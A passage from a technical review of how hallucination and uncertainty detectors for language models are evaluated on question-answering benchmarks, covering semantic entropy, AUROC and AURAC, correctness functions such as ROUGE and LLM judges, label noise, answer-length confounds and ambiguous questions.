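But the model is much less uncertain in the second set, where two of the three answers mean Paris. Semantic entropy first adds up the probabilities of answers with the same meaning. If $c$ is a group of such answers, then:

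$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x) \qquad SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\ln p(c \mid x)$$

In the second set, Paris now has a probability of 0.9 and London has 0.1:

$$-(0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.33$$

In the first set, all three answers mean different things, so grouping changes nothing.

Kuhn and colleagues grouped the answers using DeBERTa, a fairly small language model trained to judge whether one statement follows from another. Two answers go in the same group if each follows from the other. The program first attaches the question to each answer, because "Paris" on its own doesn't state anything. The researchers checked 300 of these judgements by hand for each dataset and found that about 93% were correct for TriviaQA and about 95% for CoQA.

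Requiring two answers to imply each other can separate answers that a reader would accept as the same. Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some samples said 1998 while others said 1 October 1998. The full date implies the year, but not the reverse, so the program put them in different groups and the semantic entropy was too high.

A model can phrase an answer in too many ways to list, so researchers estimate semantic entropy from samples. A simpler version ignores the token probabilities and counts how many samples share each meaning. If nine of ten samples mean Paris and one means London, the result is again 0.33. If all ten mean different things, it is 2.30, the maximum for ten samples. This version works with models that provide only text, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well as the original.

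If all ten sampled answers are "Rome", semantic entropy is zero. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a small Qwen model whose sampled answers to a mathematics question agreed on a wrong result, although its internal state showed signs of uncertainty that a probe might have caught.

On TriviaQA, Kuhn and colleagues found an average of 3.9 different meanings among the ten samples when the marked answer was wrong, and 1.9 when it was right. These are the AUROC scores for the largest model:

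| Score | TriviaQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Entropy without grouping, adjusted for length | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Number of different meanings | 0.79 | 0.66 |

Grouping by meaning helped on both datasets, but only by 0.02 to 0.03. On TriviaQA, counting the meanings worked nearly as well as the full method.

### Withholding uncertain answers

Selective prediction means withholding the most uncertain answers. Researchers measure the benefit by calculating the accuracy of the answers that remain.

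For example, the six invented answers from the discussion of AUROC, ordered from most to least uncertain, were A (wrong), B (right), C (wrong), D (right), E (wrong) and F (right).

| Withheld | Remaining | Accuracy of the remaining answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | A to F | 50% |
| A | B to F | 60% |
| A and B | C to F | 50% |
| A to C | D to F | 67% |
| A to D | E and F | 50% |
| A to E | F | 100% |

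Withholding A raises the accuracy because A is wrong. Withholding B as well removes a right answer, and the accuracy falls back to 50%. Farquhar and colleagues call the accuracy at each cut-off the rejection accuracy and summarize all the cut-offs with the area under the rejection accuracy curve, or AURAC. In this example, the AURAC is roughly the average of the last column, 63%. If the detector had ranked all three wrong answers as the most uncertain, the average would have been 81%.

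Unlike AUROC, AURAC depends heavily on the model's accuracy. If uncertainty scores are random, withholding answers doesn't change accuracy on average, so a model that is right 90% of the time would have an AURAC of about 0.90. This is higher than the 0.81 from the perfect ranking above, even though random scores don't help identify wrong answers. AURAC therefore compares detectors fairly only when they are tested on the same model and questions.

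Ielanskyi and colleagues use "selective prediction" more loosely, to describe the standard AUROC test. The system withholds no answers in this test, but the AUROC shows whether it would withhold wrong answers before right ones.

### Semantic entropy in *Nature*

The best-known test of semantic entropy appeared in *Nature* in 2024. Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used 400 test questions from every dataset in the table above except CoQA, for a total of 30 combinations of model and dataset. The models had to answer in "a single brief but complete sentence", and the answers averaged 96 characters. GPT-3.5 grouped the samples by meaning, and GPT-4 graded the answers.

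| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy without grouping | 0.691 |
| Classifier on the model's internal state | 0.687 |

The classifier was trained on answers marked right or wrong, and it did worse when those answers came from a different dataset than the test questions. P(True) also had an advantage over semantic entropy because its prompt included examples with the correct verdicts.

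Grouping by meaning raised the AUROC by 0.10, about four times as much as it had on TriviaQA in the 2023 paper. A full sentence can be worded in more ways than a one-word answer, so grouping probably had more variation to correct for. But the models, sampling temperature and marking had also changed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of answer length.

The averages have no standard errors. Farquhar and colleagues argue that consistency across datasets is better evidence, and semantic entropy's AUROC did stay between 0.78 and 0.81 across the model families and sizes. But P(True) improved as the models got larger, so its disadvantage might be smaller with today's models. An AUROC of 0.79 also means that when a right answer is paired with a wrong one, the right answer has the higher semantic entropy about a fifth of the time.

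In 2025, Ielanskyi and colleagues compared 14 uncertainty scores on question answering, averaging results over several LLM judges. Semantic entropy with length-adjusted probabilities ranked in the top three 56% of the time, more often than any other method. Without the adjustment, it did so only 13% of the time. G-NLL, which needs just one generated answer, reached the top three 38% of the time, so it is a reasonable alternative for developers who can't generate ten samples per question. Answer length alone reached the top three 31% of the time, which suggests that a method can do well on these tests partly for reasons that have little to do with meaning.

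Researchers have continued to develop new versions of the idea, and some now include question answering in their description of the problem itself. One of these newer versions, *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026), gives "fabrication in short-form question-answering settings" as another description of confabulation.

### Do the reasons hold up?

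Existing reference answers save a lot of work, but that doesn't fully explain the choice. Translation datasets also have references, and Malinin and Gales still had trouble identifying bad translations. Researchers can also reuse references across models, which is a greater advantage over span labels. A span label applies to one response by one model, so a new model needs new labels, while the reference answer "The Full Monty" works for every model that answers the question. Farquhar and colleagues could therefore test six models without paying anyone to label thousands of answers.

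Reuse works only if the question has one right answer. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) give this as a reason for using question answering, noting that even people find it difficult to judge correctness objectively in translation and summarization. This seems to be the strongest reason, although some questions have several acceptable answers. For example, the *Nature* paper includes a question about which sector of construction includes refineries and power generation, with the reference answer "Industrial or heavy civil or heavy engineering". The BSkyB question has one true answer, but a model can give it as a date or a year.

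Ielanskyi and colleagues found that most reference answers in the common datasets have only one or two words, but a chatbot often replies with a sentence. The reference "Portugal" matches one word of "Fado is the national music of Portugal", which gives an F1 below 0.3. Farquhar and colleagues required more than 0.5 when they marked short answers by word overlap, so this correct sentence would have failed. For sentence-length answers, they used GPT-4 instead because the overlap was always too small. Short references made it easy to mark the models of 2023, which mostly continued a list of questions and short answers, but they help less with chatbots.

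Automatic marking takes little work, but its accuracy varies. Kuhn and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it shared a long enough sequence of words with the reference. They marked 200 answers by hand and found that the automatic labels were 96% accurate for TriviaQA and 89% for CoQA. The automatic rule marked only about 18% of CoQA answers as incorrect, so with 11% of labels mistaken, the number of marking errors was more than half the number of answers marked incorrect. Errors like these can also favor some uncertainty methods over others.

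Question answering is also attractive because it demands relatively little of the model, as Ielanskyi and colleagues mention. This was useful in 2023, because a test needs enough right answers as well as wrong ones, and OPT answered about half of the TriviaQA questions correctly. A year later, Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages because recent models did too well with them. Easy questions are becoming a drawback as models improve, because fewer wrong answers make it harder to compare detection methods. If a model gets 200 of 400 questions wrong, a standard approximation puts the standard error of an AUROC of 0.79 at about 0.02. If it gets only 20 wrong, the standard error rises to about 0.06, and a single dataset could easily hide a real difference between two methods.

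Comparability with earlier papers is the weakest of the reasons, because two papers can use the same dataset and still run different tests. In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues used 8,000 TriviaQA questions with short answers, which they scored by word overlap. The *Nature* paper used 400 questions with full-sentence answers, which GPT-4 scored. Santilli and colleagues list seven correctness functions from recent papers, several with different thresholds. Their list also appears to swap two thresholds, giving 0.5 for the 2023 paper and 0.3 for the *Nature* paper when the papers report the reverse. Liang and colleagues add that many papers don't make their criterion for correctness explicit, yet researchers compare the results anyway. A shared dataset does make it easier to rerun older methods alongside a new one, which is a much better comparison than copying scores between papers.

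Some of these advantages also exist outside question answering. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend adding tasks such as code generation and mathematics, where a program can check the result exactly without comparing its wording to a reference. *The Origins of Stochasticity* includes both, using GSM8K for mathematics and HumanEval for code, alongside TriviaQA. Long answers are harder to add. Kang and colleagues consider them more important in practice than short ones but less studied. A long answer can be partly right and reasonably include different facts each time, so marking it poses the same difficulty that led Kuhn and colleagues to avoid summarization.

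## Who decides that an answer is wrong?

Question-answering tests can involve thousands of answers, and people check few of them, so most labels come from a correctness function. Every AUROC depends on these labels, so a faulty function can make a good uncertainty method look poor or a poor one look good.

### Four ways to mark one answer

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of how researchers test hallucination detectors, gives the example question "When was Pride and Prejudice written?" The reference answer is "1813", and the model answers "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." Most readers would accept this answer, but several common correctness functions would reject it.

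Exact match accepts an answer only if it is identical to the reference, usually after a program has converted the text to lowercase and removed punctuation. A sentence that contains the reference plus eleven other words therefore fails.

ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing the length of this series by the number of words in the answer gives precision, and dividing it by the number of words in the reference gives recall. If an answer of $n$ words contains the whole of a reference of $r$ words, then:

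$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{n+r}$$

Here $r$ is 1 and $n$ is 12, so F1 is 2/13, or 0.15. Researchers use a threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5, to turn the score into a label. With a one-word reference and a threshold of 0.3, every correct answer longer than five words fails. ROUGE-L recall doesn't depend on the length of the answer, so the sentence scores 1.

Embedding similarity uses a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, then measures how closely the two lists match. The result depends on the model and the threshold. A year alone is unlikely to reach a threshold of 0.9 when compared with a full sentence.

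An LLM judge receives a prompt containing the question, the reference answer and the model's answer. Farquhar and colleagues asked the judge whether the model's answer "means the same" as the reference and required a yes or no. A capable judge would probably accept the sentence.

| Correctness function | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Not identical | Wrong |
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.3 | 0.15 | Wrong |
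| ROUGE-L recall, threshold 1 | 1 | Right |
| Embedding similarity, threshold 0.9 | Depends on the model | Probably wrong |
| LLM judge | Yes or no | Probably right |

All of these functions rely on the reference, which is questionable here because Austen drafted the novel in the 1790s and 1813 is only the year it was published.

Correctness functions can also accept wrong answers. In another example from the same study, the model answers "23 episodes" for the length of a television season, and the reference is "24 episodes". One of the two words matches, so ROUGE-L F1 is 0.5 and the wrong answer passes at a threshold of 0.3. Embeddings have a similar weakness. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) paired correct answers with copies in which only the key fact had changed. A general-purpose embedding model gave these contradictory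 pairs an average similarity of 0.91. They were studying how to compare sampled answers, but embedding-based correctness functions use the same kind of model.

Ielanskyi and colleagues found that a widely used implementation of BLEU and ROUGE-2, two other measures of word overlap, returns zero when the answer or the reference has fewer than four words for BLEU, or fewer than two for ROUGE-2. The usual datasets have very short references, so an answer identical to the reference can score zero under BLEU.

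### Checking the functions against people

Santilli and colleagues tested how much the choice of function matters by changing it while keeping the rest of the test the same. Their experiment covered:

- seven correctness functions, of which three measure word overlap, two use embeddings and two are language models that act as judges;
- four question-answering datasets: TriviaQA, NQ-Open, SQuAD and SimpleQA;
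- four models: Falcon-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and two versions of Mistral-7B;
- eight uncertainty methods, including answer probability, semantic entropy and trained probes.

The ranking of the uncertainty methods changed with the correctness function. To find out which functions to trust, the researchers had four annotators judge whether 450 of Qwen's answers, 150 from each dataset except SQuAD, meant the same as the reference answers. The researchers told them to ignore their own knowledge and to accept extra detail unless it introduced a contradiction. The labels therefore record agreement with the reference, even when the reference is wrong.

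The two judges agreed best with the annotators. One was Qwen2.5-72B with the prompt from Farquhar and colleagues, and the other was AlignScore, a much smaller model trained to check whether one text supports another. ROUGE-L recall came next. Most of the other overlap and embedding functions did poorly, partly because of their thresholds. The best threshold varied between datasets and depended on how wordy the answers were. A badly chosen threshold could give nearly every answer the same label.

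ROUGE-L recall could replace a judge and takes little compute, but it is easy to exploit. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "London, Rome or Paris" gets a perfect score.

### Random marking errors

Suppose a correctness function makes mistakes at random, with no connection to the uncertainty scores. Some right answers end up among those marked wrong, and some wrong ones among those marked right. Let $a$ be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and $b$ the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. The formula that Santilli and colleagues derive for this case simplifies to:

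$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)(a + b - 1)$$

Random errors therefore pull every method's score towards 0.5. They don't change the expected ranking as long as $a + b$ is greater than 1, which is true of any function that does better than chance.

Ielanskyi and colleagues give a simpler formula for labels that each have a probability $p$ of being flipped:

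$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{true}}\,(1-2p) + p$$

With a true AUROC of 0.80 and 10% of labels flipped, the measured AUROC is 0.80 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.74.

Their appendix states that this assumes balanced classes, meaning equal numbers of right and wrong answers. In that case $a$ and $b$ both equal $1-p$, and the two formulas agree. But the classes in their own experiments were often far from balanced. Using their accuracies for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the first formula gives these results for a true AUROC of 0.80 with 10% of labels flipped:

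| Test | Share of right answers | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced classes | 50% | 0.74 |
| TriviaQA | 74% | 0.72 |
| CoQA | 86% | 0.67 |
| SQuAD | 94% | 0.61 |

The SQuAD figure is so low because wrong answers are rare. Out of 1,000 answers, 940 are right and 60 are wrong. Flipping the labels on 10% of each group marks 94 right answers as wrong and leaves 54 wrong answers marked wrong, so nearly two thirds of the answers marked wrong are right.

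The measured differences between methods also shrink. Two methods with true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.75 would score about 0.74 and 0.70 with balanced classes, but about 0.61 and 0.59 on SQuAD. As models make fewer mistakes, a correctness function with the same error rate becomes less suitable for comparing methods.

### Errors that follow the length of the answer

Mistakes do more damage when they have the same cause as the uncertainty score. Take four invented answers to questions with one-word references, marked by ROUGE-L F1 with a threshold of 0.3:

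| Answer | Truth | Words | ROUGE-L label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 3 | right |
| B | right | 12 | wrong |
| C | wrong | 3 | wrong |
| D | wrong | 12 | wrong |

Length is unrelated to correctness in this example, so a detector that only counts words has a true AUROC of 0.5. A perfect detector, which gives A and B a low score and C and D a high one, has a true AUROC of 1. The ROUGE-L labels wrongly mark B as incorrect, which leaves A as the only right answer, and both detectors then score 0.83.

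In real tests, too, longer answers usually have lower probabilities and so look more uncertain, and ROUGE-L F1 tends to mark them wrong. Santilli and colleagues found that several uncertainty methods correlated with length, some positively and some negatively. Simply counting tokens or characters was competitive with the uncertainty methods under the overlap and embedding functions, but ranked last under the two judges. The relative rankings of answer probability, perplexity (which adjusts for length) and the trained probes also varied greatly.

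Removing length would not remove every shared cause. Santilli and colleagues suggest that rare words could make a model less certain and also reduce the overlap with the reference. Probes raise a similar problem because a correctness function produces the labels they learn from. A probe trained on ROUGE labels may learn to predict ROUGE's mistakes, and the test would then count those predictions as correct.

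It also matters which answers have faulty labels, because different methods rate different answers as uncertain. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (Chen, Da and colleagues, 2026) compared the 10% of items rated most uncertain by semantic entropy with the 10% rated most uncertain by P(True), which asks the model whether its answer is true. Only about 15% of the items in one group were also in the other, where chance alone would give 10%. A few faulty labels could therefore affect one method's results but barely change the other's.

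Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much a researcher could gain by choosing a favorable correctness function. They compared their top-three counts for 14 scores under averaged LLM judges with the counts under whichever function suited each score best. These are some of the results:

| Score | Top three, judges averaged | Top three, most favorable function |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | 12.5% | 50% |
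| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44% |
| G-NLL | 37.5% | 69% |
| Answer length | 31% | 56% |
| Semantic entropy, length-adjusted | 56% | 67% |
| TokenSAR | 6% | 6% |

TokenSAR, which gives more weight to tokens that matter to the meaning, was the only one of the 14 that gained nothing. With the most favorable function, answer length reached the top three as often as length-adjusted semantic entropy did under the judges. A researcher who tries several functions and reports the most favorable one could therefore make an ordinary method look like one of the best, though this doesn't show that anyone has cheated.

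### ROUGE and an LLM judge on the same answers

*The Illusion of Progress* compared detectors under ROUGE-L F1, with a threshold of 0.3, and under GPT-4o-mini as a judge. The answers came from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD. These are the AUROC scores for Mistral on NQ-Open when its prompt contained no example answers:

| Score | ROUGE labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
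| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 |

EigenScore and eRank both use the model's internal states. Under ROUGE's labels, which mostly separated short answers from long ones, answer length scored higher than all of the detectors. ROUGE marked 7.8% of these answers right, while the judge marked 39.0% right, so ROUGE must have rejected at least 80% of the answers that the judge accepted.

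The paper gives the fall in perplexity's AUROC as 45.9%, which is the difference of 0.268 divided by the lower figure, 0.584. Dividing by the starting value, 0.852, gives 31%. The raw figures are clearer than either percentage because an AUROC of 0.5 is chance. Perplexity went from 0.352 above chance to 0.084, losing about three quarters of its apparent advantage.

This was the largest fall for any detector in the main comparison. With Llama on the same dataset, perplexity's AUROC fell only from 0.709 to 0.700. With Llama on TriviaQA, AUROC rose from 0.733 to 0.789 for perplexity and from 0.769 to 0.832 for semantic entropy, so the paper's conclusion that all methods drop steeply is too strong. Semantic entropy had the highest average AUROC under the judge for both models.

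The perplexity result may have another weakness. No AUROC score in the paper is below 0.5, even for detectors that barely work, and perplexity correlates negatively with length for Mistral (-0.42), although ROUGE tends to mark long answers wrong. One explanation is that the researchers reversed any score below 0.5. If so, the 0.852 could mean that *low* perplexity went with answers marked wrong, the opposite of how a developer would use it. The paper does not address this.

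Adding five example questions with very short answers to the prompt narrowed most of the gaps on NQ-Open. Mistral's perplexity then scored 0.804 under ROUGE and 0.632 under the judge, a gap of 0.172 instead of 0.268. The gap for Llama's perplexity grew instead, from 0.009 to 0.047. The examples encourage answers in the same form as the references, so ROUGE marks fewer correct answers as wrong. Replacing ROUGE with another automatic measure helped less. Without examples in the prompt, ROUGE matched the judge's labels better than BERTScore, BLEU and two other measures did.

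In a separate test, the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers without changing the facts. On NQ-Open, the AUROC under ROUGE rose from 0.852 to 0.964 after four repetitions.

The evidence that the judge is better than ROUGE comes from 200 of Mistral's answers on NQ-Open, each labeled by three people. Measured against those labels, the judge had an F1 of 0.832 for finding wrong answers and ROUGE had 0.565. However, the researchers chose cases where ROUGE and the judge disagreed. As with the hard cases in *FaithBench*, a sample full of disagreements makes the weaker method look worse than it would on ordinary answers. The study supports preferring the judge when the two disagree, but it does not show how often either is right overall.

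In the same sample, ROUGE had a recall of 0.957 and a precision of 0.401, so it caught nearly all the wrong answers but also marked many right ones as wrong. One passage in the paper's discussion contradicts this, stating that ROUGE misses many hallucinations.

### Is length a real sign of error?

The two studies disagree about length. Under LLM judges, length ranked last for Santilli and colleagues, but *The Illusion of Progress* found it competitive. These are the latter's average AUROC scores over three datasets, with judge labels and examples in the prompt:

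| Score | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of ten samples | 0.721 | 0.713 |

The average length of the samples came close to semantic entropy for Mistral, but was further behind for Llama.

The prompts are the most likely cause of the disagreement. Santilli and colleagues asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", which would make most answers similar in length whether or not the model knew the answer. *The Illusion of Progress* asked for an answer "as briefly as possible" and gave examples including "Paris" and "Cheetah". A model that knows the answer can reply this briefly, while one that doesn't may add explanations or qualifications. Length would then partly predict whether the answer is right.

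The results with and without examples fit this account. Adding the examples raised the AUROC of answer length under the judge from 0.643 to 0.671 for Llama and from 0.644 to 0.693 for Mistral. But the increases are modest, and length was already better than chance without them.

Refusals could also make length look useful for detecting hallucinations. The judge labelled them separately, but the researchers counted them as hallucinations, and "I don't have enough information to answer this question" is much longer than "Paris". With examples in the prompt, Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 questions in NQ-Open, and those refusals made up about 27% of the answers counted as wrong. But refusals can't be the main explanation for length's highest AUROC, 0.729, because it came from Mistral on TriviaQA, where the model refused only 11 of 3,842 questions.

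The choice of models explains less, since both studies used the same version of Mistral 7B. But Santilli and colleagues averaged its results with those of three other models, so a strong length effect in Mistral might not show in the average. They also compared length with a different set of methods, including probes trained on labelled answers. Length could have similar AUROC scores in both studies but rank last against stronger methods and in the middle against weaker ones.

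Some judges may also be biased against long answers. Santilli and colleagues found no sign of this in their two judges, but their plots covered only answers on which all four annotators agreed, which are probably easier to mark. *The Illusion of Progress* did not check GPT-4o-mini for this bias. Giving one model both prompts and having people mark a random sample of the answers would separate the effect of the prompt from any bias in the judge.

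Until someone does this, researchers should report answer length as a baseline even when they use a judge. A detector that can't beat a word count is of little use to a developer, whether the word count works because wrong answers are longer or because the judge is biased against long answers.

### What LLM judges still get wrong

Judges are the best automatic option for these tests, but their labels vary. The same judge can give different labels on a second run, and changing the prompt or the model can change them further. Ielanskyi and colleagues therefore recommend using several judges. They compute a separate AUROC from each judge's labels and average the results:

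$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{AUROC}_k$$

where $K$ is the number of judge runs. This differs from letting the judges vote on each answer and computing one AUROC from the winning labels. Their judges came from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek families, with two prompts and two temperature settings. One prompt asked whether the answer meant the same as the reference, and the other whether it was correct given the reference as an example.

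With one judge, the standard deviation of the AUROC reached 0.04, which is as large as many of the differences between published methods. Using four judges halved it, and using more than about ten brought little further benefit. Marking all the experiments with multiple judges cost about $40, so cost is a weak reason to use only one.

The standard deviation halved because the researchers averaged the AUROC scores of four judges drawn at random, with replacement, from a fixed pool. Four such draws always halve it, whether or not the judges share a bias. Averaging reduces the variation that comes from the choice of judge, but it can't remove a mistake that all the judges make.

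Faulty references are one source of such mistakes. Ielanskyi and colleagues inspected the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their judges disagreed most, and most of them had obvious labelling problems:

- One question asks what kodkods, margays and caracals are types of. The reference is "(Wild) at", apparently a damaged copy of "Wild Cat".
- Another asks who became Prime Minister of Canada "in November last year", without giving the year. The reference is Justin Trudeau.
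- A question about a Canadian-born actor accepts "County of Sutherland", a place in Scotland, because the actor's surname is Sutherland.

These 15 questions can't show how common such faults are, because the researchers selected them for disagreement. They also can't reveal a faulty reference that every judge follows.

Santilli and colleagues found that AlignScore was among the functions closest to human labels, but Ielanskyi and colleagues found that it ranked uncertainty methods differently from all the other functions. They used its smaller version with default settings and suspect that adjustments would help. Santilli and colleagues recommend comparing any judge with human labels before using it on a new task or dataset.

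A judge can also be wrong for the same reason as the method it is testing. If one model both supplies the P(True) scores and marks the answers, the same misconception may lead it to give a false answer a high score and mark it correct. The benchmark would then wrongly count that score as a success for the method. Using a judge from a different model family reduces this risk, although models trained on similar text may still share misconceptions.

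### Thresholds and majority labels

Studies from 2026 re-examine two choices that researchers often make without much discussion. One is the threshold for counting an answer as correct. Chen and colleagues reproduce an earlier result in which the ranking of uncertainty methods became unstable as this threshold varied. A judge that answers yes or no has no numerical threshold, but whoever writes its prompt still has to decide how close an answer must be to the reference.

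Chen and colleagues describe a deeper difficulty, the "judge problem". Nobody can observe how uncertain a model should be, so researchers compare its uncertainty with whether its answers are correct, which is itself uncertain for open-ended answers. Chen and colleagues propose checking individual facts against evidence instead of relying on a model's overall verdict. This would help with long answers, where one label covers both true and false statements. It would change less for short factual questions, because the answer is often a single fact already and a judge still has to compare it with the evidence.

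The other choice is which answer gets the label. The usual test labels one answer but computes the uncertainty score from other samples. An alternative is to take a majority vote over the samples. If 12 of 20 samples are right but the single answer is wrong, the usual label is "wrong" and the majority label is "right". The two labels will differ mostly on questions where the samples disagree, which sampling-based methods score as uncertain.

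A majority label fits these methods better because it is based on the same samples as the score. The single answer is closer to what a user would see, so labeling it is better for deciding whether to show it.

Hoche and colleagues tried both kinds of label. They trained a small model to judge whether two sampled answers give the same fact, and used it in place of the usual comparison step in semantic entropy and related methods. With labels on the single answer, this improved the AUROC in 120 of 126 comparisons, and they report that majority labels led to the same conclusions. This supports their own method, but it doesn't show that other methods would keep their ranking when the labels change. They also trained the small model on answers that an LLM judge had marked right or wrong. If it learned tendencies that the judge in the final test shares, it could have an advantage under either kind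 of label.

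## What does question answering leave untested?

Even with a perfect correctness function, a high AUROC shows only that wrong answers usually got higher uncertainty scores than right ones on one set of questions. A detector can achieve this just by recognizing hard questions, and it can score well on average while almost never catching one kind of error.

### Recognizing hard questions

A model may know a lot of science and little history. A detector that had only learned to tell the two subjects apart would rank many wrong answers correctly, without any information about whether the model knew a particular fact. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) examines cues like this in the usual datasets. One cue is the form of the question. In the Mintaka dataset, Llama 3 8B answered 73% of yes-or-no questions correctly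 but only 40% of those that asked for a number. Faulty reference answers can also create shortcuts. The ParaRel dataset asks what field Daniel Bernoulli worked in and accepts only "physics", although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. If many such questions have incomplete reference answers, a detector can learn that answers about people's fields are usually labelled "wrong".

To measure these shortcuts, Seo and colleagues trained a classifier that knew nothing about the model under test. A small text encoder turned each question into a list of numbers, and the classifier learned to predict from them whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. The encoder has only 22.7 million parameters, so they assume that it captures the subject and form of a question but few facts. They then subtract the classifier's AUROC from that of an ordinary probe, which uses Llama's internal state just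 before it answers:

$$\text{contribution of the model's own state} \approx \text{AUROC}_{\text{probe}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{question only}}$$

Across six datasets, the question-only classifier reached an AUROC of between 0.67 and 0.83. Its best result was on ParaRel, which covers 31 subject areas. Seo and colleagues trained each detector on 15 of these areas and tested it first on new questions from the same areas, then on the other 16:

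| Detector | Same subjects | New subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Question-only classifier | 0.826 | 0.576 |
| Probe | 0.888 | 0.703 |
| Confidence in the first token | 0.710 | 0.595 |
| The same, with an instruction to answer in one word | 0.692 | 0.731 |
| Probe combined with one-word confidence | 0.890 | 0.761 |

On familiar subjects, the probe scored only 0.06 higher than a classifier with no access to the model. On new subjects, its AUROC fell by 0.18, and a single confidence score from a one-word answer outperformed it.

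The probe's lead over the question-only classifier grew to 0.13 on the new subjects, and Seo and colleagues conclude that it made more use of the model's own state there. The larger lead doesn't establish this, because AUROC can't go above 1 and the question-only classifier had already scored 0.826 on the original subjects, so the probe could gain at most 0.174 there. The probe achieved about a third of the possible gain on each set of subjects, so it may have used the model's state about as much on both.

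Recognizing hard questions could help a developer whose users always ask about the same subjects, but it can't show which of two answers to the same question is better. Seo and colleagues could not apply their subtraction to confidence scores, because a single number can hold little information about a question's subject. Their results therefore raise concerns mainly about trained probes. Anyone who tests a probe should report a question-only baseline and include subjects that were not in the probe's training data.

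### Questions with more than one answer

Uncertainty methods assume that a model is more likely to be wrong when its answers vary. But a model asked to name a desert animal may reply "camel" once and "scorpion" the next time, and both answers are right. If it chooses among $N$ animals with equal probability, its semantic entropy is $\ln N$. For eight animals that is 2.08, the same score as a model that guesses blindly among eight capital cities.

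Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, built 539 sets of three related questions to study this problem. GPT-5 rewrote questions from an existing dataset, and people checked and corrected the results. In the list below, the second example comes from the paper and the other two are invented to match it:

- A question with one right answer: "Which side supported the king in the English Civil War?"
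- A question for which any of several answers will do: "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War."
- An ambiguous question that leaves out a necessary detail: "Which side supported him in the war?"

They tested 16 uncertainty methods on five models, with GPT-5 as the judge. For ambiguous questions, the judge marked a response right only if the model asked for clarification. The score is the prediction rejection ratio, which Malinin and Gales used for translation, here on a scale from 0 to 1 and for withholding up to 75% of the answers. These are some of the averages over the five models:

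| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus ambiguous questions | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Confidence that the model states in words | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Entropy without grouping | 0.587 | 0.425 | 0.439 | 0.426 |
| Answer probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |

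All 16 methods did better on questions with one right answer, the kind that standard tests are meant to contain, than on questions with several. Semantic density, which combines token probabilities with the similarity of the sampled answers, ranked first on questions with one right answer but eleventh on questions with several, and stated confidence fell from second to last. Semantic entropy rose from sixth to first, although its score also fell. The models were about as accurate on both kinds of question, so difficulty doesn't explain the drop in scores.

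How well stated confidence works also depends heavily on the model. On questions with one right answer, it scored 0.855 for GPT-4.1 and 0.427 for Llama 3.1 8B, so its average score describes neither model well.

When questions were ambiguous, the models almost never asked for clarification. They often settled on one interpretation and repeated it, so their uncertainty scores were lower than for ordinary wrong answers, even though the judge also marked these responses wrong.

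*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) labels ambiguous questions differently from Goloburda and colleagues. One of its datasets includes the question "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?" and accepts both "anagram" and "dyslexia" as correct. Goloburda and colleagues would count either answer as wrong if the model gave it without asking for clarification. A high uncertainty score for the same answer would therefore be a false alarm under the first labeling and a correct warning under the second.

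Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that error rates rose clearly with semantic entropy on unambiguous questions but changed little on ambiguous ones. This also affects standard tests, since a Qwen model labelled about 16% of TriviaQA questions as ambiguous. Training separate error predictors for ambiguous and unambiguous questions, or adjusting the scores for ambiguity, raised the prediction rejection ratio of some methods by more than 10 points out of 100 on standard datasets. Some of the apparent failures of uncertainty methods on TriviaQA may therefore be due to ambiguous questions.

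### Errors that a model repeats

A detector that compares samples can't catch a wrong answer if the model gives it every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call such an answer a self-consistent error. They took the model's most likely answer and 15 random samples at a temperature of 0.5. They counted a self-consistent error if the answer was wrong and all 15 samples meant the same thing.

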